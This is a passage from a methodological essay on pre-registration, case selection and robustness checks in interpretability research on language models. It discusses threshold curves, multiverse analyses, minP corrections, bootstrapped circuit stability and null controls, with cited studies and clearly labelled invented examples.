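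The four also differ in what outsiders can verify about the timing. Richards published a repository with its full history and an archived release. The archive contains both the plan and the measurements, so readers have to rely on the repository's history to check that the plan came first. Merin committed the plans to a private repository and published a list of when each one reached the host, but couldn't recover the time of the first run for five studies. Chen promises to release the plans when the paper is published.

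| | Richards | Merin | Chen | *Polymorphism Is Rotation* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of registration | One frozen plan in a repository | A frozen plan for most studies | Written plans with decision rules | Numerical bars set before analysis |
| Can a third party check the timing? | Largely, from the public history | Partly, from a published list | Not until the plans are released | Only if the earlier paper that set out the plan has a reliable date |
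| Does it cover case selection? | Yes, for passages and planes | Yes, in the city test | In part, including the extension to 400 neurons | Hardly: one bar gives a number of samples |
| Deviations | One revision before the data | Several, listed by analysis | At least one setting | One by its own count, at least three as described |
| Predictions that failed | 2 of 3, and 1 undefined | No clear share, since most entries are labels | No clear share: the main comparison succeeded, the ranking test did not | 1 of 4 bars, and the other 3 couldn't fail |

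The last row is the hardest to fill in. Only Richards listed his predictions in a countable form, and his 2 of 3 counts a reversal and an effect near zero together. Merin wrote a much more detailed appendix but rarely specified the expected label. If researchers numbered the predictions in their plans and gave the expected outcome of each, readers could compare failure rates across studies.

These preprints show that pre-registration is feasible in interpretability, even for someone working alone, and that authors who try it will publish results that went against them, as all four did at least once. Even if these were a random sample of registered studies, four out of four would be compatible with a true rate of such reporting as low as 40%. The sample is far from random, because people who volunteer for this extra work probably care more than most about reporting failures, and someone who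 froze a plan in a private repository and disliked the result could abandon the study without anyone knowing.

These studies also don't show that pre-registration makes findings more reliable. None of them has a comparison group of similar studies without a plan, and an author who reports a failure may still report successes that don't hold up. To test whether pre-registration helps, other researchers would have to repeat registered and unregistered findings on new cases and compare how many hold up.

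## When does pre-registration fail to protect a result?

A timestamp can't show that a researcher registered her plan before she traced the model, because she can download an open model and run it in private. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* that in any study of existing data, it is hard to verify that registration came before analysis.

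The time, effort and money required usually discourage researchers from trying many versions of a study. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, experiments on people leave many choices open, but every extra version takes recruitment, payment and time. Machine-learning benchmarks are easy and inexpensive to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave researchers fewer choices. Tracing a small open model is also easy and inexpensive, but researchers can still choose which facts, layers and measures to use.

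Looking early can also do more damage in a tracing study than in a psychology experiment. Suppose text and speech don't differ, and a researcher finds a significant difference by chance. If she were studying people, she would have to recruit new participants for the registered study, which would have only a 5% chance of another significant result. In a tracing study, she can register the same model, facts and random seeds, run the same code again and get the same p-value, so the registered test is certain to be significant too.

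*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) describes the same problem in research that compares statistical methods on simulated data. The researchers invented a prediction method that they expected to have no advantage, registered a fair comparison, and found no advantage. They then changed how they generated the data, dropped a competitor that did about as well, and reported only the favourable conditions, which made the method appear better than the remaining competitors. They did this openly, as a demonstration. If they had instead made the changes first and registered only the final version, the registration would have had a valid timestamp, but the study would still have recommended a method with no real advantage.

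### Ways to limit early looking

A researcher can register her plan before she has the cases she will analyse. After registering, she can write new prompts, record new voices, or draw facts at random. The facts themselves can't be brand new if she is studying recall, because a model can recall only what was in its training data. For a random draw, she names in the plan a pool of facts and a future public number, such as a lottery result, that will determine the selection.

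How much a random draw helps depends on the size of the pool. Suppose she has secretly traced every eligible fact and found a chance difference with p = 0.01. She then registers a test on 150 facts drawn from the same pool. If the differences have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier examples, the results are:

| Eligible facts in the pool | Chance that the registered test is significant |
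| --- | --- |
| 150, so the test uses all of them | 100% |
| 180 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 10% |

If cases are drawn at random from a large pool, a researcher's undisclosed knowledge of the cases gives her little advantage. But the hypothetical plan for text and speech expected only about 180 eligible facts, so a random draw would hardly help there.

Registering an analysis for a model that nobody has released yet, as Thomas and colleagues propose, stops researchers from looking at that model early, but they can still look at related models. SpiritLM's text traces were nearly identical to Llama 2's, so someone who had traced Llama 2 could have predicted them. This is harmless if the pattern reflects how such models work. But if the pattern came from the chance selection of facts, it could reappear in a new model that processes those facts similarly. The researcher therefore needs new facts as well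 as a new model. She also needs a rule for converting her choice of layer, because layer 15 is about halfway through a 32-layer network but about a third of the way through a 48-layer one.

Someone else can hold the test facts and release them only after registration. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* mentions a project in which one research group simulated the data and another analysed them. In a tracing study, withholding the test facts would stop the researcher from tuning her threshold to them, unless they came from a public dataset that she could have traced in full. Readers would still have to trust that the other party kept the facts secret and didn't choose them with a result in mind.

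The same paper recommends blinded analysis, a standard practice in particle physics. In a tracing study, a colleague could decide at random, for each fact, whether to swap the text and speech labels. The researcher could then see how large the differences were, but not whether they mostly favoured text. She could revise her exclusions while blinded without steering the result, provided she didn't run the model herself with the labels visible.

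Disclosing pilots helps readers judge what a researcher knew when she registered, but it depends on her honesty. For example, Cochran (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a language-model agent could answer questions as well from a reorganised collection of 709 linked notes as from the original. The reorganisation was meant to keep the agent from loading a large index. A pilot showed that the agent never loaded the index anyway, so Cochran made answer quality the main outcome instead.

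In the pilot, answers from the reorganised notes scored higher (7.11 out of 8, compared with 6.56). In the registered study, which used a different model as judge, the scores were 6.32 and 6.30. Cochran kept the pilot data out of the main analysis but reported both sets of scores, so readers can see that the apparent advantage disappeared. If a researcher leaves a pilot out of the report, readers have no way of knowing about it.

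### Two studies that departed from their plans

Registration can also fail by accident, as it did in Cochran's study. The final plan specified that the agent would answer each question twice under each combination of notes and tools, for 960 answers in total. But Cochran uploaded an outdated draft to the public registry, which doesn't accept changes after registration. That draft specified three answers per combination, or 1,440 in total, and didn't include the power calculation behind the lower number.

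Cochran's version history indicates that good-looking results did not prompt an early stop, though someone who read only the registered draft might suspect they did. Registering the draft instead of the final plan probably made no difference to the result. The reorganised notes would count as no worse if the study could rule out a loss of 0.5 points, and its confidence interval ruled out any loss above 0.27. A third set of answers would have had to favour the original notes by about 0.7 points to change that conclusion. Comparing the hash of the uploaded file with that of the final plan would have revealed the mistake immediately.

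A departure in the grading matters more. The plan required Cochran to revise the grading guide and regrade every answer if Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, was below 0.60 between the model judge and a human grader. Kappa was 0.23, but Cochran didn't regrade. Cochran discloses this and points out that kappa can be low when nearly all answers get the same score. This helps explain the low kappa for correctness, where the graders gave identical scores 85% of the time. For citations and padding, however, they agreed only 56% and 49% of the time, and Cochran accepts that this disagreement was real.

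The reorganised notes did better on citations and padding, but slightly and significantly worse on the combined measure of correctness and completeness. A regrade might therefore have turned the tie into a small loss, probably of less than 0.5 points. Disagreement between graders could do more harm in a tracing study, because the grades determine which facts enter the analysis.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated another researcher's test of whether a model's reasoning is more reliable when its uncertainty about the final answer falls at every step. The plan included a Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from several tests and holds the smallest to the strictest threshold, but the analysis code left it out. Cochran applied the correction later, and no verdict changed because the largest of the four p-values was 0.0000092. The correction would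 have mattered in the constructed example, where the p-values were 0.037 and 0.11, because with two tests it requires the smaller one to be below 0.025.

Another error in the same code did change a verdict. The plan was to compare a learned filter for unreliable answers with a simple rule, with both accepting the same share of answers. But on one set of mathematics problems, the code let the filter accept 87% of answers and the rule only 59%, and the filter showed no significant advantage. When Cochran equalised the shares, the filter had a significant advantage on both sets of problems for the main model, with false-positive rates 1.4 and 15.5 percentage points lower.

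Many answers had tied scores, however, and Cochran chose how to break the ties after seeing the first result. Cochran broke them at random and averaged over 100 draws, which leaves little room to influence the outcome. But the interval for the smaller advantage starts at just 0.3 points, so that verdict is not very secure.

Running the frozen code on made-up data before registration and checking the output line by line against the plan would probably have exposed both errors. Both studies examine what models write rather than their internals. They also come from one researcher who reports deviations in unusual detail, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

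### A registration for a different question

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories replicated new findings in social and behavioural science in 86% of attempts, compared with an average of about 50% in earlier replication projects. The laboratories used large samples, pre-registration and other practices meant to improve rigour, and the paper stated that all its analyses were pre-registered.

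The project was registered, but for a different question. Bak-Coleman and Devezer point out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the original plan was to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists investigate them. The data didn't support that hypothesis, and most of those results went into the supplement. The plan didn't include the replication measures and analyses behind the project's main published claim.

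The journal retracted the paper after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica Hullman (2024), who served as a reviewer in the investigation, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. Besides the missing registration, the notice lists misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". These problems don't show that the findings replicate poorly, but readers can't tell what the replication rate would have been under a measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

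A registration protects readers only if someone compares it with the paper. In a blog post written before the retraction, Jason Collins remarks that the journal's reviewers apparently hadn't. Imai and colleagues surveyed 519 experimental economists, and 70% said they check registration documents at least some of the time when they review a paper. A tracing study could mislead readers in the same way if its abstract called it pre-registered without qualification when the plan fixed the layer and the noise but not the inclusion threshold.

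### Measured effects in other sciences

After the retraction, the 86% figure is no longer evidence that registration works. Most of the remaining evidence comes from comparing registered studies with unregistered ones. Maziarz (2026) reviews this evidence in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* and considers it mixed, though he thinks it suggests some benefit.

In medicine, Kaplan and Irvin compared large trials published before and after 2000, when the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Null results were more common afterwards. Registration may have contributed by making it harder to hide or rework a disappointing result, but so may other changes in how researchers run trials.

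In psychology, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared meta-analyses, which pool published studies, with pre-registered replications by many laboratories. The meta-analyses gave significantly larger effects in 12 of 15 cases. This seems to be evidence that registered studies inflate effects less, although Maziarz cites it as a sign that they may still inflate them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of registration, because multi-laboratory replications also tend to have large samples and to be published whatever they find.

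*Measuring transparency in the social sciences* reports that researchers publish more null results when a funder or journal requires pre-registration or uses Registered Reports. Part of this increase could come from journals publishing null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished, rather than from more disciplined analysis.

The evidence from economics is the most relevant to how to write a plan. Brodeur and colleagues analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking. But more careful researchers may also write more detailed plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. Researchers were not randomly assigned to register in any of these comparisons.

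Pre-registration also often falls short in practice. Maziarz cites a finding that researchers failed to report all their planned hypotheses in about half of pre-registered psychology experiments. According to figures that Collins cites, more than 90% of randomised trials in economics are never entered in the profession's registry, and only half of the rest are registered before the intervention begins, which amounts to fewer than 1 in 20 of all trials.

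It is uncertain how far this applies to tracing, because the evidence comes largely from studies in which researchers had to collect new data after registering. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* expresses doubt that simulation research would benefit as much, because researchers can run their simulations first and register afterwards. Researchers tracing an open model can also run their analyses before registering them.

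### Vague plans and bad rules

Pre-registration gives little protection when the plan is vague. A plan to "analyse facts that the model knows" permits all 36 combinations of scoring rule, threshold and modality rule from the first section. A plan that requires at least 4 of 5 correct answers in both modalities still permits three, because it doesn't specify the scoring rule. If the results under any two scoring rules have a correlation of 0.75, choosing the best of the three results raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 10%.

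An incomplete plan therefore gives some protection, a view Maziarz attributes to Hardwicke and Wagenmakers. Lakens and colleagues want a plan to determine every decision, which is difficult because researchers don't always notice they are making one. Observers of a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands saw the team settle some questions without considering any alternatives, so the team could not have registered those choices.

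Tracing researchers have an advantage here, because a computer carries out nearly the whole study. They can register the code that scores the answers and selects the facts, which can't run until someone has settled every step. But the code also has to match the written plan, as Cochran's missing correction shows.

A precise, pre-registered rule can still be a bad one. In the study of reasoning steps, Cochran decided in advance to split each answer into steps at blank lines and to exclude any problem with fewer than two usable steps. This excluded almost none of the answers from some models but 14.0% of Mistral's answers to one set of problems. The prompt had asked for each step on its own line but hadn't mentioned blank lines. Mistral often separated its steps with single line breaks, so the software treated the whole answer as one step.

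Cochran later examined 100 of these problems, 14 of which the rule had excluded. Splitting at every new line would have given all 14 at least two steps. Cochran fixed the rule in advance and so couldn't have chosen it to favour a result, but the rule still selected different cases for each model. The plan included a check under other splitting rules, but Cochran hadn't run it.

A researcher who discovers such a problem can report the planned result alongside the result under a better rule, and label the new rule as a later choice. Most of the economists surveyed by Imai and colleagues would accept a departure from the plan if researchers document and justify it. A small pilot with every model would have taken less work, since a few of Mistral's answers would have revealed the mismatch before registration.

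### Incentives across a field

Maziarz argues that even perfect pre-registered plans wouldn't solve the replication crisis. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small choices of design and analysis. Researchers therefore have a reason to register whichever defensible version of a study seems most likely to give a new result. He calls this "pre-hacking". Each team follows its plan honestly, but together the teams search through many versions, and the literature fills with registered studies that contradict each other.

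Even without this incentive, if 20 teams independently test an effect that doesn't exist at the 5% significance level, we should expect one false positive on average, and the chance of at least one is 64%. Researchers may also know in advance which choices produce large effects. For example, a drug company can register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. An interpretability researcher could require 5 correct answers out of 5 because she knows that tracing tends to give sharper peaks for facts the model is confident about.

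Maziarz is probably right about the incentives, and Saynova and colleagues showed how strongly tracing results can depend on the choice of cases. But Maziarz's argument is about a whole field, and he accepts that registration can make individual results more credible. Two teams that register different thresholds and get different results may both be right, because they are estimating different quantities. If all 20 teams register publicly, readers can also find the 19 studies that found nothing, when they might otherwise see only the one that succeeded.

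### Exploration and early commitment

Much of interpretability is exploratory, so requiring researchers to commit early could hinder discovery. Economists have similar worries. In a survey by Imai and colleagues, the need to explore the data was among the main reasons for not registering a study, and a substantial share of respondents expected registration to reduce creativity. Rubin and Donkin, whom Maziarz cites, go further and argue that exploratory tests can be more convincing than confirmatory ones, partly because a researcher who is openly exploring has less need to force a significant result.

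These are good reasons not to require registration for every study. If researchers had to register before their first look at a model, they would probably write vague plans or test hypotheses they already knew to be safe. Registration is more useful once someone has a specific claim. For example, Merin found a better way to read digits from hidden states in exploratory work, then registered a replication on another model. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* likewise considers registered plans especially important for late-stage studies of a method, and suggests that researchers who are reluctant to commit to a plan do a preliminary run and disclose it.

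When cases are scarce, keeping exploration and testing separate can leave too few for a reliable test. SpiritLM, for example, recalled only 70 facts correctly from speech. If the true difference between text and speech is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 12, a test on all 70 facts has about a 55% chance of detecting it. Setting half of them aside for exploration cuts that to about 32%. The researcher may do better to explore all 70, label the result exploratory, and collect more spoken facts before registering a test.

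## What else makes a result less dependent on the choice of cases?

A researcher with only 70 facts may decide not to register anything yet, but she can still protect her result in other ways, most of which also help a registered study. These safeguards address three problems. A study may answer the wrong question because its cases aren't the ones the claim is about. Its finding may be a false positive. Or its estimate may be unstable, so that a slightly different sample of cases or a minor change of settings would alter it a lot.

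### The effect at every threshold

A researcher who can't justify requiring 4 correct answers out of 5 rather than 3 can report the effect at each threshold. She needs to trace each fact only once, because she can trace every fact that the model got right at least once and then filter those traces by threshold.

In another invented study, the model gives 5 correct answers out of 5 for 40 facts, 4 for another 40, and so on down to 1. (A fact's score is the lower of its scores in text and speech.) The researcher measures the difference between text and speech at two layers, and the differences have a standard deviation of 12 points. These are the averages in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

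| Correct answers required | Facts | Layer 15 | Layer 30 | Layer 30, only facts with exactly this score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40 | 4.2 (0.5 to 7.9) | 0.4 (−3.3 to 4.1) | 0.4 |
| At least 4 | 80 | 4.0 (1.4 to 6.6) | 3.1 (0.5 to 5.7) | 5.8 |
| At least 3 | 120 | 4.1 (2.0 to 6.2) | 1.6 (−0.5 to 3.7) | −1.4 |
| At least 2 | 160 | 4.0 (2.1 to 5.9) | 1.3 (−0.6 to 3.2) | 0.4 |
| At least 1 | 200 | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) | 1.0 (−0.7 to 2.7) | −0.2 |

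At layer 15 the difference is about 4 points whatever the threshold. At layer 30 it is significant only with a threshold of 4 (p = 0.021), and nearly all of that difference comes from the 40 facts with exactly 4 correct answers (last column). If speech changed how the model recalls facts it knows well, the effect should also appear in the facts with 5 correct answers, but their average is only 0.4.

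The layer 15 column looks steadier than it should because its rows share facts. Two-thirds of the facts in the third row are also in the second. Separate averages for each score avoid this problem. At layer 15 they are 4.2, 3.8, 4.3, 3.7 and 4.0.

She can also drop thresholds altogether and model the difference $d_i$ for each fact as a function of its score $s_i$:

$$d_i = \alpha + \beta s_i + e_i$$

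The slope $\beta$ is 0.05 points per additional correct answer at layer 15 and 0.66 at layer 30, with a standard error of 0.6 at both, so there is no clear trend at either layer. A trend isn't ruled out, though, because the interval at layer 15 still allows the difference to change by 4 or 5 points between facts with one correct answer and facts with five.

Five answers also give only a rough estimate of a fact's true accuracy, which flattens the slope. If true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimated slope averages 71% of the slope that true accuracies would give with five answers per fact, and 91% with 20.

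A threshold curve makes it hard to hide a false positive that depends on one cut-off. It also helps with the wrong-question problem, because a reader who cares only about well-known facts can look at the top row. But it can't show anything about facts that were never in the pool, such as those SpiritLM can recall but GPT-2 XL can't.

### Every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis applies the same idea to other choices. The researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, runs every combination, and reports all the results. A specification curve plots the estimates, usually from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each one underneath. A permutation test can then check a hypothesis about all the estimates together, such as whether the median effect is zero. A tracing study could do this for the 36 combinations of scoring rule, threshold and modality rule from the first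 section.

Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, point out that the results of a multiverse analysis may conflict and leave a paper without a clear message. They also worry that the median can hide a real effect. If 99 unsuitable analyses find nothing and one good analysis finds the effect, the median is zero. A tracing multiverse could easily have this problem, because effects are small for facts that the model usually gets wrong, and every combination with a threshold low enough to include those facts pulls the median down. A researcher could also raise the median by adding near-copies of the analysis she prefers.

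If 30 of the 36 combinations give a significant difference, they aren't 30 independent confirmations, because they mostly use the same facts. If the combinations disagree, they may be defining different populations, each with its own correct answer. In that case, the median across them doesn't answer a question anyone would ask. A multiverse analysis protects against selective reporting and shows how much the estimate depends on the listed choices, but researchers still have to decide which population the claim is about.

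It also covers only the choices the researcher thought of. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which many teams tested one hypothesis on the same data. The choices the organisers identified explained 2.6% of the variation in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

### Corrections for overlapping tests

A researcher who wants to report her best result can adjust its p-value for the others she tried. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which for layer 30 in the invented study gives 5 × 0.021 = 0.10. Holm's correction increases the larger p-values by less but, as Mandl and colleagues note, adjusts the smallest exactly as Bonferroni does, so it doesn't help someone who wants to report only the smallest.

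Both are too strict when tests overlap. If two thresholds happened to admit the same facts, Bonferroni would still double the p-value, although the second test had given the researcher no second chance. The minP method avoids this by working out how small the smallest p-value would tend to be if there were no effect anywhere:

$$\tilde{p} = P_0\Big(\min_{1 \le j \le m} P_j \le p_{\min}\Big)$$

$P_0$ is the probability when all $m$ null hypotheses are true, $P_j$ is the p-value that test $j$ would then give, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest p-value she actually got. For the invented study, she could estimate it like this:

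1. For each fact, flip a coin, and swap the text and speech results if it lands heads.
2. Run the test at all five thresholds on the swapped data, and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often the recorded value is 0.021 or less.

Every swap applies to all five thresholds at once, so the shuffled tests overlap just as the real ones do. The adjusted p-value comes out at about 0.065, compared with 0.10 under Bonferroni. That still isn't significant, but a real effect would have a better chance of surviving the correction. (She tested two layers, so strictly she should include all ten tests, which would raise both figures.)

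Mandl and colleagues took the idea from cases such as a study that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy (p = 0.0034). The study had tested many other foods. When critics randomly shuffled the babies' sexes, at least one p-value that small appeared in about 28% of the shuffles.

Their own example used hospital data on 3,163 operations to test whether blood oxygen during brain surgery affects complications. They identified 48 defensible analyses, which differed in choices such as how to handle missing values and where to put the cut-off for high oxygen. Then they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. At least one analysis gave a significant result in about 70% of datasets with 100 patients and 76% of datasets with 3,000. With 48 independent tests, the rate would have been 91%. The observed rates correspond to between 23 and 28 independent tests, so Bonferroni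 corrects for roughly twice the effective number of tests. The minP method kept the rate at 5%.

However, shuffling by swapping text and speech makes sense only if the selection rule treats them alike. If the researcher picked facts by their text answers alone, the real data may already favour text by chance, and the swaps would spread that advantage across text and speech. She could then conclude from a significant result that text and speech differ, but not whether the model or the selection rule was responsible. Mandl and colleagues describe a similar problem with shuffling data that include confounders.

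A correction deals only with false positives from the tests that the researcher includes. A significant minP result is evidence that at least one threshold has the effect, but it doesn't establish which one.

### Resampled cases

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much a circuit result would change with a different sample. It uses EAP-IG and other gradient-based methods to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on three tasks: indirect object identification, comparing years, and subject-verb agreement.

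They mainly used the bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they had a new dataset in which some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets and repeated the whole search on each. In other experiments, they generated new datasets from the same templates or paraphrased the prompts.

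To compare two circuits with sets of connections $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The circuit error in the last column is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the model's.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Overlap this implies for two circuits of equal size | Average circuit error |
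| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72% | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 88% | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 0.150 |

An overlap of 72% is far more than two random circuits would have in a network with thousands of connections, so the methods find something repeatable. But more than a quarter of each circuit changed with a different random sample of cases.

The order of the rows is odd, because two new datasets should differ by chance about as much as two bootstrap datasets of the same size, so the first two rows ought to be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual connections are to sampling noise. That doesn't seem to explain the order, because new datasets also contain sampling noise. It would be explained if the new datasets were larger. The third row isn't quite comparable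 with the others, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb task.

Part of the instability comes from the cut-off for including connections in the circuit. Suppose a connection needs an average score of 1.0, and its true average is 1.05 with a standard error of 0.10. It will be included 69% of the time, and two independent samples will give different results 43% of the time, even though its estimated importance barely changes. The same thing happens to facts near an inclusion threshold. Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts by about half its average, and the gradient-based estimates often by more than their average, so many connections may well be close enough to the cut-off for this to matter.

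Changing the method's settings had larger effects. For the comparison of years in one Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, and the reported Jaccard index of 0.086 means that they shared only 3. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with circuit errors of 0.19 and 0.20. On indirect object identification, circuits of 9 and 6 connections shared just one. This instability matters less, because circuits found with these settings disagreed with the model on about 69% of prompts, and nobody would publish such a circuit as an explanation.

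Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index is above 0.8. The index weights all connections equally, so a circuit could fall below 0.8 because its least important connections vary between datasets, even if its core stays the same. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't distinguish this from changes in the core.

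In a tracing study with several prompts per fact, such as PRISM, the researcher should resample facts rather than prompts, because resampling prompts makes the results look more stable than they are. She should also repeat the selection step in each resample, so that the final interval reflects the variation in which facts pass the threshold.

The bootstrap can't fix a biased pool, however. If she resamples only the facts that passed, the excluded facts never appear in any resample, so a result that holds only for easy facts may look stable.

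### Controls that should find nothing

A good way to check a method is to apply it where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

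The paper repeats the joke with an untrained version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights were random. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tested whether activity along each of several directions in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant, and a probe, the kind of simple classifier that Merin used, predicted the sentiment better than chance.

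These two results have different causes. According to the paper, the correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's success may not be a statistical error. A random network still turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different vectors, so a probe can presumably learn which words go with good reviews. The information is in the vectors even though the network hasn't learned anything about sentiment. Taking the probe's accuracy as evidence that the network works out sentiment would therefore be a mistake that no statistical correction could fix.

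*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar reports for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. It recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a network that lacks the mechanism. This can take little compute, because twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 (the smallest possible value is 1/21).

A fully random network is a weak baseline for causal tracing because almost any trained model would outperform it. The random network can't complete any facts, so none would pass the inclusion threshold. If the researcher instead used facts that the trained model completes correctly, the random network would give every answer a probability close to zero, and adding noise to the subject could barely lower it.

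The paper lists milder options, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the model. Controls that run through the selection rule seem even more useful here. PRISM's invented subjects are one example, because a model can't have memorised where "Serok Nuvrome" was born. In another, the researcher collects two sets of text answers for each fact, labels one set "speech", and puts both through her whole procedure. Any gap must then come from the procedure. If she selects facts using the first set, and every fact has a true accuracy of 0.8, she'll find the 9-point gap calculated earlier.

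Random circuits can also serve as a control. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared published circuits with 100 random ones in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). A circuit passed if it was convincingly more faithful than 90% of random circuits, which with 100 comparisons means beating at least 96. The circuits for indirect object identification and for comparing years passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. That is reassuring, but the test would be easy to pass if the random circuits were the same size as the published one. If someone generated 20 random circuits of that size and kept the most faithful, it would have an 88% chance of truly being more faithful than 90% of such circuits.

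Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the model's.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary connections. They judged this by comparing the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one they had added at random, using a Bonferroni correction.

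They applied these tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two were synthetic, in models compiled from computer programs rather than trained, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Of these, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the last two tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the last. The remaining two, for comparing years and for indirect object identification, failed all three. Removing about half of the connections from the circuit for comparing years, or about a fifth from the one for indirect object identification, did not make it less faithful.

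A circuit passes these stricter tests unless the data provide evidence of a flaw. Using fewer prompts therefore makes a pass more likely, which is the opposite of what a safeguard should do. Shi and colleagues say they didn't study how often their first two tests miss a real flaw. Anyone who uses these tests should report the smallest flaw they could have detected with the sample used.

A null control mostly catches false positives and procedures with a built-in bias. It can't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. The two circuits with 3 connections in common, for example, might both beat every random circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem, and recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, along with tests that could distinguish between them. Difficult cases can provide such tests, because two circuits that reproduce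 all of a model's correct answers may still differ on its mistakes. This is another reason to report agreement on errors separately.

### Scrutiny from outside

All of these checks depend on the researcher choosing to run them. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that other people need a better way to check the researcher's work. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded that both papers were partly right but could not be compared directly because of their methods.

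They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for a paper. They also propose guidelines based on what proves useful there, and a system that records which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each new claim depends on.

Their draft guidelines already cover case selection to some extent. They recommend testing on random samples or the full data, and reporting the failures, to prevent cherry-picking. They also recommend using several kinds of corrupted prompt for activation patching, since the choice can change the outcome. The guidelines are not meant to become a checklist that gives a false sense of rigour.

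It's hard to say whether the platform would have resolved the conflict any sooner, because Wu and colleagues had to do new research, which a forum can't make anyone do. The record of dependencies looks more promising for the problems discussed here. If someone finds a fault in the selection rule behind a widely reused dataset such as Known, the record would show which later results might be affected. This would mainly help readers spot claims that rest on the wrong cases. It wouldn't prevent a false positive, though a posted replication might expose one.

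Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for more disclosure within the paper itself. Their concern is with identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. When a researcher patches a component and the answer changes, for example, she usually assumes that the patch didn't activate some other route that normally lies idle. They want authors to do five things:

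1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, or state what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

The evidence for this comes from two audits. In the first, one coder read 10 well-known papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them, although 6 discussed some assumptions. Five of the 10 used a measure such as faithfulness in place of the missing argument, and 3 more did so in part. In the second audit, two coders covered 30 papers and again found no such section. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers used a measure in place of the argument, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled.

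The second audit is weaker than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract can't contain a numbered section, so a count of 0 out of 30 was almost inevitable. The coders also often disagreed, with agreement beyond chance of 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on the substitution. Lin and Liu present their counts as support for a norm, not as estimates for the whole field, and the argument for disclosure doesn't really depend on them.

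None of the assumptions they list for activation patching concerns the choice of cases, but the format they use would suit assumptions that do. A tracing paper could include the assumption that facts passing at 4 out of 5 represent all the facts the model can recall. A threshold curve would test this. If the assumption failed, the conclusion would apply only to the facts the model recalls most reliably. Stating the assumption helps with the wrong-question problem and gives critics a specific claim to challenge, but it doesn't reduce false positives or make an estimate more stable.

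### Choices that nobody listed

Authors can disclose only the choices they notice. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to find the others. It uses language models to read the code and written reports from many analyses of the same data, extract each decision, and group the alternatives into forks. It works without a predefined list of decisions.

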